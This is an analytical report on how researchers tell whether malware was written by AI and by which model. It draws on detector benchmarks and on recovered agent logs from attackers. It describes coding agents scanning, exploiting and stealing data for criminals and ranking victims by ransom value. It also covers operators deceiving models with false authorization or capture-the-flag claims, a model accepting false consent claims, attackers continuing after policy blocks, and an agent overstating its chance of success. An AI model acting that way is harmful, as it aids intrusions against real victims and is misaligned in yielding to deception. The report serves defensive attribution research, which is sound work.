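Slopoly has extensive comments, logging, error handling and accurately named variables, but these could come from a conscientious programmer as well as a chatbot. The more interesting signs are the places where the code falls short of its own description. A comment gives the script the title "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". C2 is short for command and control, the system attackers use to direct their malware. Polymorphic malware changes its own code to avoid recognition, which Slopoly can't do. The script also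 contains a function for jitter, random variation in the timing of its messages to the attackers, but never uses it. IBM suggests that the function may be left over from repeated rounds of work with a model.

A human programmer could have left both signs, since programmers abandon features and criminals exaggerate what their tools can do. IBM also believes that a separate program, a builder, produced the script and may give each copy different settings and function names, which the developer might have called polymorphic. It is therefore about right to say that a language model "likely" wrote the script.

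IBM infers from the script's quality that a less advanced model wrote it. This inference is weaker, because a vague prompt or clumsy editing can also produce mediocre code.

### How well software detects AI-written code

Classifiers, software that learns to sort examples into categories, might detect regularities that analysts miss. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two million programs in nine programming languages, including code from 77 models. In the basic test, the classifiers learned from solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++, then labeled other programs as written by a human or an AI.

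The researchers scored the detectors by macro-F1, which counts both false alarms and misses, gives the human and AI categories equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The detectors averaged 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of problem, 0.42 on the same kinds of problem in new languages, and 0.20 on research code or general software in familiar languages. Random guessing scored 0.46 over the whole test, and none of the trained detectors beat it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model not trained for the task, scored 0.62 on a small sample when the researchers had it reason step by step.

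Every detector misclassified some of the same human-written programs as AI-written, but each AI-written program was correctly identified by at least one detector. The researchers read those human-written programs and found no consistent AI-like traits, only differences from the human code used to train the detectors. Malware analysts who rely on such detectors could therefore mistake unusual human-written code for AI-written code.

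Malware probably differs from the code these detectors were trained or tested on. The benchmark also excludes programs that are extremely short, poorly structured or impossible to parse, and much malware fits that description.

Another test, on which the detectors generally scored higher, had four categories: human, AI, hybrid and adversarial. Hybrid code was human work that a model had rewritten or completed, and adversarial code came from models that researchers had prompted or trained to write like people. The best detector, ModernBERT, labeled 78.1% of the AI programs and 7.4% of the human ones as AI, so an AI program was about 10.6 times as likely as a human one to get that label. With the earlier prior of 20%, the label would raise the probability that a model wrote the program to about 73%. That would help an analyst choose which files to examine, but it wouldn't establish whether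 a model wrote any of them.

### Editing, translation and compilation

In the same test, ModernBERT correctly identified only 39.1% of the hybrid programs, which have both human and AI authorship, and labeled 58.1% as fully AI-written. Parts of TuxBot are also hybrid, since a model converted exploits that people had devised.

Some AI-generated code imitates human style. ModernBERT misclassified only 7.3% of these adversarial programs as human-written. However, *Droid* (2025), an earlier study on which AICD Bench builds, found that two detectors were good at catching disguised AI code but poor at recognizing human code. A detector that flags code more readily can catch more disguised programs, but it also raises more false alarms.

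*Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (2024) found that comments separated human from AI code better than any other feature, but comments are the easiest clue to remove. It also found little overlap between the features that identified AI code in single functions and those that did so in whole classes, which are larger units of code. A detector that works on short snippets may therefore fail on a complete program.

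Some patterns remain even without comments. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models write 50,000 programs and trained classifiers to tell which model wrote each one. Their own classifier was 95.8% accurate at choosing among five OpenAI models. Its accuracy fell only to 90.0% after a tool shortened the names in the code, and to 89.9% after the researchers obfuscated the programs (deliberately made them hard to read) and then partly restored them. With all 20 models to choose from, its accuracy was 86.0% on the original code, 83.6% with shortened names, and 79.9% after obfuscation and partial restoration.

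The researchers conclude that models differ in how they organize a program and move data through it, as well as in their choice of words. The study included no human-written code. Its classifiers can only label a program as the work of one of the known models, so they would attribute a human programmer's work to a model too. Code that remained obfuscated was harder to classify, partly because obfuscation makes programs much longer.

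Less is known about the effect of translating a program into another programming language, which Tihanyi and colleagues leave to future work. The drop from 0.63 to 0.42 in AICD Bench shows that detectors have trouble with languages they weren't trained on, but it doesn't measure the effect of translating a particular program.

Compilation removes still more of the evidence, and IBM expects AI-written malware to be much harder to spot once compiled. Research on human programmers is consistent with this. *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?* (Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an influential study that had identified programmers from compiled code, and achieved significantly lower accuracy than the original study.

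Models may leave more durable traces than people do. In *Tracing the bloodline of LLM-driven polymorphic malware*, Jeon reports that when a model rewrites malware, it leaves patterns that remain after compilation, for instance in how it divides a program into functions. Jeon uses these patterns to group related samples, which could help researchers trace a family of malware. Deciding whether a model or a person wrote a single unknown file is a different task.

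### Careless authors, changing habits and false trails

Signs in source code mostly reveal attackers who didn't remove them. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) asked an AI coding tool for a simple script that copies a folder to a server. The script had a descriptive filename, readable variable names and explanatory comments. The researchers kept these features for clarity, but point out that a real attacker would remove them.

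An attacker who reads the code before using it will probably delete disclaimers, replace placeholders and notice unused functions. Analysts are therefore more likely to recognize AI use in poorly made malware than in well-made malware, and may conclude that AI-written malware is poorly made. We can infer little from Slopoly's mediocrity about the quality of AI-written scripts that nobody recognized.

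The signs also change with the models. In IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026), an X-Force researcher called the malware's mediocrity "likely temporary", because models will improve and attackers will get better at prompting them. If so, leftover functions and exaggerated descriptions will become rarer. Classifiers also become less accurate as new models appear. When Orel and colleagues tested how well detectors identified the family of models behind a program, the average score was 0.15 for models from the training data and 0.05 for new models from the same families.

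Human habits also change. Programmers who work with AI every day may pick up its style, and they paste its code into their own. A comment style that was unusual in human-written scripts in 2024 may be common a few years later, which lowers its likelihood ratio even if models haven't changed.

Finally, attackers can plant signs. Tihanyi and colleagues warn of "style spoofing", deliberately imitating a particular style. An experienced group might add beginner's comments to look like amateurs, or have a model rewrite its code to hide its programmers' habits. In the second case the signs of AI would be genuine, but an analyst could still misjudge the group's skill. Emoji and disclaimers take seconds to add, but the reasoning in TuxBot would be much harder to fake because it appears across many files and addresses the specific problems in each.

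### Do several weak signs add up?

Huntress and IBM rely on a combination of signs. They can reasonably argue that a person might write fussy comments, leave a placeholder or color the output, but that few people would do all three in the same script.

Several signs together can be strong evidence that a language model wrote a script if the signs are independent, meaning that among AI-written scripts, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to have another, and the same is true among human-written scripts. Suppose that emoji, line-by-line comments and colored output each appear in 30% of AI-written scripts and 10% of human-written ones. If they are independent, all three appear together in 2.7% of AI-written scripts and 0.1% of human-written ones. The likelihood ratio is 27, so finding all three raises the probability that a script is AI-written from a prior of 20% to 87%.

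But the three signs might always occur together, because some authors like friendly, well-explained scripts and others don't. In that case, finding all three is no more informative than finding one, so the ratio stays at 3 and the probability at 43%, as for emoji alone.

A program's purpose affects its style. Orel and colleagues note that research code often has extensive explanatory comments, while solutions to algorithmic problems have few. An administrator who writes a script for colleagues may also add comments, error handling and colored messages to make it easier to use. Giving a detector more information can make it less accurate. When the researchers gave their simpler classifiers information about program structure in addition to word patterns, scores on the basic test fell to 0.18, well below the 0.46 for random guessing.

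In the Huntress script, the colors and the web page both reflect an interest in presentation, so they shouldn't count as two separate signs. The placeholder is part of the fifth fallback, and someone who patched a script together from forum posts could have ended up with the fallbacks, the placeholder and the "FULLY FIXED" title. The five signs therefore fall into roughly two groups.

The two groups of signs are still persuasive together because they point to different kinds of author. A programmer who cares enough to design a report would normally notice that the server name was missing, and one who patches together borrowed code is unlikely to bother with a report. Both groups make sense if a chatbot wrote the code for a careless user.

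The signs in Slopoly are harder to treat as separate pieces of evidence. Its comments, logging and clear names all belong to one tidy style, and an unfinished human project could explain both the unused function and the ambitious title. To measure how strongly such combinations indicate a language model, researchers would have to count how often the signs occur together in malicious scripts whose authorship they already know.

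## Attackers' recovered project files and agent logs

Researchers who recover an attacker's working files may be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code without guessing from its style. A coding agent's session log contains the code the model produced and the request that led to it. Several research teams published findings from such material in 2026.

### What a coding agent leaves on disk

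A coding agent works in a loop. The user types a request, and the model replies with text or with an instruction to use a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file. The agent carries out the instruction and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or needs the user's help, so one short request can lead to dozens of commands.

The agent saves much of this on the user's own computer. Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, cataloged the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave behind. For a researcher studying misuse, the most useful records are these:

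| Record | Contents | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Prompts, replies, commands and their output | Who proposed, wrote and repaired each piece of code |
| Session index and prompt history | Titles, times, what the user typed | When and how often the user worked with the agent |
| Standing instruction file | Directions that apply to every session | The purpose of the project and the user's methods |
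| Permission list | Commands the agent may run without asking | How much freedom the user gave the agent |
| Settings | Chosen models, connected tools, trusted folders | Which models and services the agent could use |

Suppose an attacker used an agent to make *collect.ps1*, the invented script that copies every spreadsheet from a computer. The log might show that the attacker asked for "the finance files" and the model suggested looking for spreadsheets, wrote the script, and fixed it when it failed. Or it might show that the attacker specified every step and the model only corrected a typing error. Both processes could produce the same script, so a researcher would need the log to tell the two attackers apart.

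According to Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026), the logs of a single long task can be spread across many files. The main agent may start child agents to handle parts of the job, and it compacts long conversations, continuing from a summary of the earlier exchanges. A researcher who recovers only some of the files may therefore have a command without the request that led to it.

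### VoidLink's planning documents

VoidLink is a malware framework for Linux computers and cloud services, made up of components that an attacker can combine. Check Point Research discovered the first samples in December 2025 and initially attributed them to highly skilled developers who knew several programming languages and understood operating systems in depth.

Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (January 2026) gave a different account, based on files the developer had left in an open directory on a server. They included source code, planning documents and files from TRAE, a programming environment with a built-in AI assistant. TRAE automatically saves key parts of a user's guidance to the model. The files showed that the developer had started by asking for a design and a work plan. The developer also gave the assistant a small existing codebase and referred it to a text file that probably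 contained ideas for the control system.

The earliest planning document, dated November 27, 2025, sets out a 20-week schedule for three teams, each with its own programming language. Other documents describe the project as taking 30 weeks. But a test report dated December 4, one week after the first plan, describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. By then someone had submitted a compiled version to VirusTotal.

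Check Point concluded from several pieces of evidence that a model wrote almost all of the code. TRAE's files show that an AI assistant was used at the start of the project, and the source code follows the exposed coding rules very closely, down to individual file headers. The researchers also gave the planning documents to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE and had it build the framework one stage at a time. The new code began to resemble the original in structure and content.

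This experiment shows that a model could have produced VoidLink from the documents. Human programmers following such detailed rules might have written similar code, so the dates are stronger evidence that a model wrote it. Writing 88,000 lines in seven days means more than 12,000 lines a day. The developer may have begun before November 27, and some of the code could have come from the earlier codebase, although Check Point believes VoidLink replaced it completely. Even if the work took a month, the pace would have been nearly 3,000 lines a day, which is very fast for a small team.

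Check Point also infers that one person "likely" directed the project, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of AI use. The three teams seem to have existed only in the model's plan, so they aren't evidence of a large group. Two people could still have shared the work, and a second person might have appeared in the parts of the conversation history that Check Point didn't have.

The difference between the planned 30 weeks and the actual one week is a poor estimate of the time AI saved. The schedule was apparently a model's plan for teams that didn't exist, so it is weak evidence of how long this developer would have needed alone.

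Check Point found VoidLink at an early stage and reports that nobody had used it against victims. Without the open directory, analysts would probably still think an expert team wrote it. Its developer was apparently skilled, and the compiled malware lacked the clumsiness that made Huntress and IBM suspect AI in the scripts they examined.

### A thousand sessions from one server

VoidLink's files contain a plan and its result, but little of the conversation in between. In June 2026, the malware analysis group OALABS published an analysis of a much fuller record.

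OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who broke into a server and used it as a staging host, a base for attacks on other computers. The server's owner downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, then gave it to the researchers. The directory held more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, which recorded the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, and the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Because there were so many sessions, OALABS had Claude build a program to help analyze them. Other tools and logs in the directory documented break-ins at at least 14 companies.

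The attacker did most of the hacking through Claude Code. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he preferred vague requests such as "recon this". The agent then looked for exposed services and possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, checked whether it had gained access, and collected data. After each successful break-in, it wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. One report, called "Goldmine", ranked the victims by how much money the attacker might get from them.

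OALABS concludes that the agent provided much of the technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack. The logs are good evidence of how the attacker and the agent divided the work, but a vague prompt doesn't prove ignorance, since an expert who trusts an agent might also type "recon this".

The attacker's other mistakes make him look inexperienced. He kept his files on a server whose owner could copy them, and he once asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name. That was very careless, but he may still have been able to hack on his own. We would need examples of his earlier work to find out what he could do without the agent.

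The attacker asked for ways to profit from the stolen data and received a list of suggestions, but OALABS found no confirmation that he made any money. The models issued only ten policy blocks in the whole collection, most of them while he was asking about money, and he could usually continue after a block.

Some of the recovered sessions belonged to a software developer. The attacker had copied Claude Code from the developer's server, along with months of logs about website design and other harmless projects. OALABS put the sessions in chronological order and found that the server had been compromised on February 2, 2026, and that the attacker had copied everything to his own server on February 16. The theft itself appears in the logs because the attacker used Claude to carry it out. If the researchers had assumed that one installation meant one user, they would have mistaken the developer's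 work for the attacker's.

### The Talos collection and the role of skill

In August 2026, Cisco Talos compared a wider range of operators using prompt logs and other files from computers running agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online.

Talos describes about a dozen cases, chosen to show the breadth of its findings, and calls its corpus "significant", but it doesn't give the total number of actors or logs. Its report that most actors could persuade the models to comply might therefore mean six people out of ten or ninety out of a hundred.

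Its main finding is that an actor's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. One operator, who understood little about programming but seemed to control almost 2,000 Android TVs, had a model build a basic tool for flooding servers with traffic. He couldn't repair or improve it himself, and the model increasingly objected to helping him.

A bulk-mail operator shows the point more clearly, because he was skilled in email delivery but not in programming. He wanted to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked, so he sent real messages and recorded which ones arrived. He understood how email companies limit and filter mail, and he contributed several of the ideas behind the system. But he left nearly all the programming to the agent, sometimes with no more instruction than "u do it".

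The resulting platform worked badly. Its messages failed an authentication check throughout the period Talos could observe, its delivery statistics contradicted one another, and one dashboard crashed. The operator often noticed the problems but relied on the agent to solve them, and the agent spent much of its time fixing faults its own earlier changes had caused. AI let the operator build a system he probably couldn't have programmed alone, but it couldn't make up for his inability to check the code.

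Talos contrasts these operators with the people behind Hephaestus, a framework that divides an attack among more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 playbooks. The agents can go from gathering information about a victim to establishing lasting access without human help. Talos found evidence of several successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia.

These examples fit the finding on skill, but Talos judges both the operators' skill and their results from the same files. Someone whose tools work well will look skilled, even if the tools' quality is due to the model. A better test would measure skill separately, for instance from programs the same people wrote before they used AI.

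The OALABS attacker also doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the finding, because he seemed unskilled but still broke into at least 14 companies. Perhaps skill matters less for attacking poorly defended companies with known techniques than for building a reliable platform. He may also have been more capable than he seemed from his prompts.

### What the files connect to AI

Three of the Talos cases show how much depends on which files researchers recover.

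The first operator exploited React2Shell, a security flaw in software that many websites use, to collect passwords and access keys. Talos recovered the agent's standing instruction file, the configuration, the finished tools and their output, but no conversation with the model. The instructions required the agent to start at least three to five research agents before writing code for any new service. A permission list let the agent run 121 types of command without further approval, including some that tested stolen credentials.

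These files show what the operator wanted and how the agent was supposed to work. They don't show whether the agent followed its instructions, which of its permitted commands it ran, or which parts of the tools it wrote. To judge the operator's ability, Talos had to examine the code, where it found duplicated sections, incorrect labels and features that didn't work as advertised.

A report on this operation could quote any of three numbers, but only the smallest is evidence of data that the operator obtained. The instruction file mentions an original list of 90 million web addresses. A later list contained 9,180 hosts, and the names of the output files suggest that the operator collected data from 54 targets. If the tool tried every host on the later list, it obtained data from about 0.6% of them, but the recovered files may not cover every attempt.

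The second operator mined the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's computers. He got in through programs for downloading files over BitTorrent, most of which still had their default passwords. His network peaked at 582 connected miners, and records from the mining service confirm that he received payments. He also used AI across his wider server environment. In the recovered sessions, he asked an agent to log in to servers, repair authentication and change code.

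But none of those conversations connects the agent to the mining tools. He may have written the tools himself, used a different chatbot, or built them with the same agent in sessions that Talos didn't recover. Talos suggests that AI helped him compensate for uneven programming skills, and the logs support this for his server work in general, but not for his mining. A researcher who found a miner and agent logs on the same server might easily count the mining as AI-assisted anyway.

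He also had plans that he may never have carried out. He asked whether one AI could direct others on three servers, and later imagined controlling a permanent team of them through the messaging app Telegram. Talos found no evidence that this system operated. Logs contain ideas as well as actions, and only a command with its output is good evidence of an action.

The third case consists of 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking operator who tested Brazilian shopping and health care websites, among others. The conversations clearly show that AI was central. The model ran more than 500 commands, wrote programs, interpreted the results and drafted a report on the weaknesses it found. It is hard to tell whether this was misuse.

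Some of the material looks like the work of a legitimate consultant. The operator worked on a test version of one application, kept spreadsheets of tests, and supplied a report attributed to a security company. But the operator also had the model try about 1.9 million passwords against a site, none of which worked. In the logs, the operator acknowledged that one server didn't belong to the target, then tested passwords against it anyway. The logs can't show whether the operator had permission for the work, because any contract granting it would be kept elsewhere.

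Another person in the Talos collection left better evidence that their testing was authorized. Their instruction file named a private bug bounty program, listed which hosts they could test and which were off limits, and restricted the agent to certain kinds of testing. Talos thinks this was probably a legitimate researcher using AI to work faster. A count of "AI-assisted hacking" based only on commands could include this person alongside the Monero miner.

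### Evidence from other exposed servers

Gambit Security, a company that investigates cyberattacks, obtained several sets of logs from attacks on organizations. One set came from an extortion group called Aurora, or Aur0ra, which used SpaceX's coding agent Cursor. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* reports that Gambit analyzed 28 publicly accessible chat sessions. It also reports that the group used the agent in networks it had already compromised, so these findings don't show that AI carried out the break-ins.

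The agent scanned networks, set up remote connections and tried to exploit weaknesses. According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, many of its commands failed at first, but some succeeded after the attackers refined their instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports ten victims in total between April 8 and May 26, 2026.

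The logs don't show how much the agent contributed to each attack. According to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*, which draws on Reuters' reporting, Reuters couldn't independently determine this or whether every break-in led to data theft and extortion.

CloudSEK, another security company, separately examined an Aurora operator's exposed home directory. The directory contained the Cursor logs, stolen credentials, the program for encrypting victims' files, and the operator's shell history, a list of typed commands. The ransom note in the encryption program matched Aurora's published note exactly. CloudSEK concludes that the operator deployed this program personally. Shell history usefully supplements a session log because it can show what the person did without the agent.

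Gambit also studied a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in late June 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports intrusions into six organizations, including an Australian energy utility, and links the operator to two earlier compromises.

A third Gambit investigation covered attacks on nine Mexican government agencies. According to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*, investigators recovered 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands across 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Gambit estimates that Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the commands on the victims' systems.

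That is good evidence that the attacker relied heavily on the agent. But it doesn't mean the agent did 75% of the work, because commands vary widely in importance. An agent may use ten commands to look through a folder, while the attacker needs only one to choose the next victim.

Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an open directory of 2,431 files. The company, which tracks attackers' servers, found the directory by looking for machines that resembled known control servers. The attackers used Claude Code to run commands and keep track of sessions, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning. The agent had standing instructions, kept in a file, to create, test and improve copies of websites for stealing passwords.

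The directory contained evidence of attacks at different stages. The attackers had scanned more than 5,890 government hosts in ten countries. Hunt.io confirmed intrusions into a Thai government system, an Afghan government application and two Taiwanese companies, but the attackers had only probed eight other Taiwanese organizations. In the United States, Hunt.io found scans of NASA hosts and copies of two local governments' web pages, but the copies contained no code to steal passwords. Counting every organization named in the files as a victim would greatly exaggerate what the attackers had achieved.

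Another exposed server belonged to an operation called Bissa scanner. The server held more than 13,000 files and evidence of over 900 successful exploits, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, which summarizes an analysis in *The DFIR Report*, a publication about intrusions. Claude Code assisted the operation, but the exploits can't be credited to the agent alone.

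The largest published number of messages, 8,257, comes from the security company SOCRadar. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, reports that the company found the messages on seven exposed servers connected to two ransomware groups, along with stolen credentials and 46 builds of encryption programs. This may not be more material than the OALABS attacker's 1,000 sessions, because a session can contain many messages. Reports also count prompts, commands and files, so their totals can't be ranked or added together.

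### What the operator told the model

An unaltered session log reliably shows what someone typed, but what they typed may be false. Attackers have a reason to lie to a model that may refuse to help them, and many of the operators in these cases claimed to be doing authorized work.

One Chinese-speaking operator in the Talos collection repeatedly described his project as a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practice hacking on systems built for the purpose, but the targets appeared to be real AI and video services, including platforms for live surveillance cameras. Over two long sessions, the agent performed more than 4,200 actions and found recordings that anyone could access without an account. Talos could check the operator's description against the targets' addresses and the recordings.

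In the bulk-mail logs, the operator told the model that the people on his lists had once used his website. The model raised doubts at first, but then accepted the claim and invented an explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies. Someone who read only the later messages would see the model stating the operator's claim as fact. Talos checked the claim against the operator's own descriptions of the lists, old forum posts and the website's registration records, and rejected it.

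Models also make claims about their own success. In one of the Aurora chats, the agent predicted that a proposed attack had a "VERY HIGH" chance of success, but many of that agent's commands failed. The agent working for the Chinese-speaking operator was more accurate when it tried to take control of a server. Its tests seemed to crash the service, but the remote connection never arrived, and the agent recorded that the attack had failed.

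Researchers need evidence from outside the conversation to establish that an attack succeeded. For example, the mining service recorded the Monero miner's payments independently of anything he told an agent. Stolen databases are also useful, since a victim can confirm that the data is real. There is no such evidence for the OALABS attacker's profits, only a model's estimates of what the data might be worth.

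### Missing logs and careless attackers

Even a large set of logs may be incomplete. An attacker can delete old sessions, work on several computers, or get help from a chatbot in a browser, which the coding agent doesn't log. The forensic guide *Lab Notes* (2026) warns that someone who has taken over a developer's computer can delete or modify Claude Code's logs. The computer's owner can do the same. Most attackers had little reason to falsify files they didn't expect anyone to read, but researchers can be more confident in a log when its times and commands match records from the victim's systems.

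Users can't alter or delete the logs that providers keep, but those logs are also incomplete. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) points out that the session transcripts Anthropic offers its business customers omit local configuration.

The most serious limitation is that nearly all of these cases began with an operational security failure. Attackers who make such mistakes may also write poorer prompts, check less of the code and choose easier victims. We know much less about attackers who encrypt their disks, delete their sessions and close their servers.

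VoidLink shows that capable developers can also carelessly expose their files. But Check Point Research treats the case as an exception. In its review of early 2026, it notes that most observable evidence comes from criminal forums, where relatively unsophisticated users dominate and more capable actors leave far fewer traces.

Selection can also work in the other direction, making heavy AI users easier to find. Unit 42 studied an attacker whose autonomous agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed the whole operation, including its session logs. CloudSEK found the public home folder of another operator, who ran several coding agents with every safety approval turned off. Attackers who let agents manage servers unsupervised have more ways to expose files by accident, and the agents leave detailed logs for researchers to find. Exposed servers may therefore overrepresent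 attackers who depend on AI, as well as careless ones.

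## Identifying the model and the person behind the code

Reports on AI-assisted malware often confuse which model produced the code with who directed it. Knowing one is little help in working out the other. For example, PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from a Chinese model, but a Russian group used it. Analysts who have identified a model still need other evidence to identify the attacker.

### Records that name the model

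The best evidence of which model was used is a record of the request. A coding agent's session log may include the model's name, and malware that calls a model at runtime usually has to specify which one. A provider's web address or an API key in a recognizable format identifies the company, but not which of its models was used.

These records show the model the user requested, which isn't always the model that responds. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that sold cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. A log from one of those customers could list Claude as the source of code that another model wrote. The name of the coding agent doesn't reliably identify the model either, since the operators Hunt.io investigated ran a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code.

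### "DeepSeek" in the file name

Without a record of the request, analysts have to infer the model from traces in the file. The security company Arctic Wolf collected 22,331 files that matched its AI-related YARA rules between February 2025 and February 2026. It concludes that R1, a model from DeepSeek, had an "outsized influence" on this malware. In one subset its analysts reviewed by hand, more than half of the samples had names beginning with "deepseek_".

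Arctic Wolf thinks attackers exported code from DeepSeek and kept the filename it came with. That is plausible, and anyone could test it by exporting a few scripts and comparing the names. But a malware author might also have chosen the name, or used the brand as a lure, as with the cryptocurrency miners that have "ChatGPT" in their filenames. The filename also isn't part of the file's contents, so anyone can rename a sample before uploading it to a repository without changing its hash.

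A model's name is better evidence of which model was used when it also appears inside the program. A worm called deepseek_rootkit, which spreads through poorly protected servers and mines Monero, uses the name in its log messages, installation paths and self-update system, so an uploader didn't simply rename it. The developer could still have named the project after DeepSeek and written it with something else.

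The "more than half" figure is also weak evidence about the whole collection. The subset appears to be the 92 scripts that Arctic Wolf selected for close study, about 0.4% of the files. One selection criterion was the presence of distinctive attribution markers, and a name beginning with "deepseek_" is an obvious example.

Arctic Wolf also relies on timing. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and submissions of matching files rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March. But the counts begin after the release, so we can't compare them with submissions before it.

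The strongest evidence for DeepSeek is a numbered "citation" tag found in comments and code, which Arctic Wolf calls characteristic of DeepSeek's web-search mode. But another service built on DeepSeek's freely available models might produce the same tag, and Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many files contained it.

IBM was more cautious about Slopoly and said it couldn't determine which model had written the script. That was the right decision, because many models produce the signs it relied on.

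### Recognizing a model by its style

Researchers have trained classifiers to recognize individual models by their style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on C programs, *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on solutions to programming puzzles, and Tihanyi and colleagues on JavaScript. In a harder test from Orel and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier must name the model's family, such as Google's Gemini, or recognize that a person wrote the code. A 2026 research contest, SemEval Task 13, set a similar problem, and *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes one of the 34 entries.

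| Study | Possible answers | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | 5 models | C, with comments | 95.4% accuracy |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | 10 models | JavaScript | 94.6% accuracy |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 models | Four languages, with comments | F1 0.98 |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 models | Four languages, no comments | F1 0.93 |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 models | Python without comments, after training on other languages | F1 0.70 |
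| Orel and colleagues | 11 families or human | Nine languages, some new models | Macro-F1 0.33 |
| Skurla and colleagues | 10 families or human | Several languages, some new models | Macro-F1 0.40 |

As with macro-F1, a perfect F1 score is 1. The high scores come from closed tests, in which the classifier had already seen code from every possible author. It would misattribute code from any other author. Bisztray and colleagues didn't test unseen models or deliberate changes of style. DeepSeek was the hardest model to recognize in their closed test, where the classifier correctly identified 723 of its 800 programs.

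Guo and colleagues had all four models solve the same puzzles. Their system estimated which features of a program came from the puzzle and subtracted them, leaving those that varied between models. On Java code, the system identified the right model 93.2% of the time from the remaining features, but only 24.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, from the puzzle features alone. It had much more trouble with uncommented code in an unfamiliar language. Comments also helped in Bisztray and colleagues' tests, where removing them lowered one standard classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%.

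The test from Orel and colleagues is closer to a real investigation, where the author may be a person or a new model. Their best classifier recognized 80.7% of the programs from OpenAI's models but only 7.0% of those from DeepSeek's. It labeled programs from Google's Gemma models as DeepSeek's almost as often (6.3%), so its "DeepSeek" label would hardly help an analyst decide between the two.

Accuracy alone can hide such failures. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a classifier that was 88.4% accurate at naming the family, but people had written 88.4% of the programs, so always answering "human" would have been just as accurate. The trained classifier's macro-F1 was 0.086, which rose to 0.345 when the researchers gave the rarer families more weight in training.

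Asking a model whether it wrote the code doesn't work either. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tried this with five models on three sets of tasks. They averaged each model's accuracy on its own code and on other models' code, so that guessing would score 50%. The results ranged from 49% to 58%. When a model had to pick its own program from a pair, it usually chose the longer and better documented one. GPT-5 picked correctly in 81.9% of its comparisons with Grok 4 Fast, but always choosing the longer program would have been right 97.5% of the time.

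*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a whole set of programs came from one suspected model. The test scored at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it needs about 2,000 samples and the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to them. A malware analyst often has a single script and no access to those probabilities.

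These studies show that models have recognizable styles. But none tested malware, and none supports identifying a model from the style of one unfamiliar script.

### Language and other clues to the person

Analysts who want to identify the attacker often start with the language of comments and prompts. Arctic Wolf grouped its samples into six language clusters:

| Cluster | Capability | Typical malware | Stated confidence |
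|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | High | Control panels, ransomware, remote-access tools | High |
| English (global) | Low to high | Data stealers, code that can't run | Medium |
| Portuguese / Brazilian | Low to medium | Partial stealers, unrealistic designs | High |
| Turkish | Medium | Tools for testing antivirus evasion | High |
| Indonesian | Low to medium | Tools for attacking websites | High |
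| Chinese (inferred from YARA data) | Medium to high | Malware for cloud systems | Medium |

Arctic Wolf doesn't explain whether its confidence is in the grouping, the capability or the authors' origin. The grouping is easiest to defend, because anyone can check which files contain Russian comments. Comment language is weaker evidence of where the authors live, since millions of people outside Russia speak Russian and English comments could come from almost anywhere.

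Language models weaken this clue further. Fluent Turkish comments used to suggest that someone who knew Turkish had worked on the file, but an attacker who doesn't know the language can now get them from a model. Samples in the Chinese cluster contain DeepSeek's citation tags and planning notes in Simplified Chinese, which either the attacker or the model may have written.

Prompts that an attacker typed are better evidence about the attacker than comments in finished code, because the slang, spelling mistakes and switches between languages are the attacker's own. But attackers can write in a second language or use a translator.

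Infrastructure can provide a more specific link. Malware that sends stolen data to a Telegram bot has to carry the bot's secret token. Two files with the same token send their data to the same bot, even if their code is different. Arctic Wolf published several such tokens and named the malware families that contained them.

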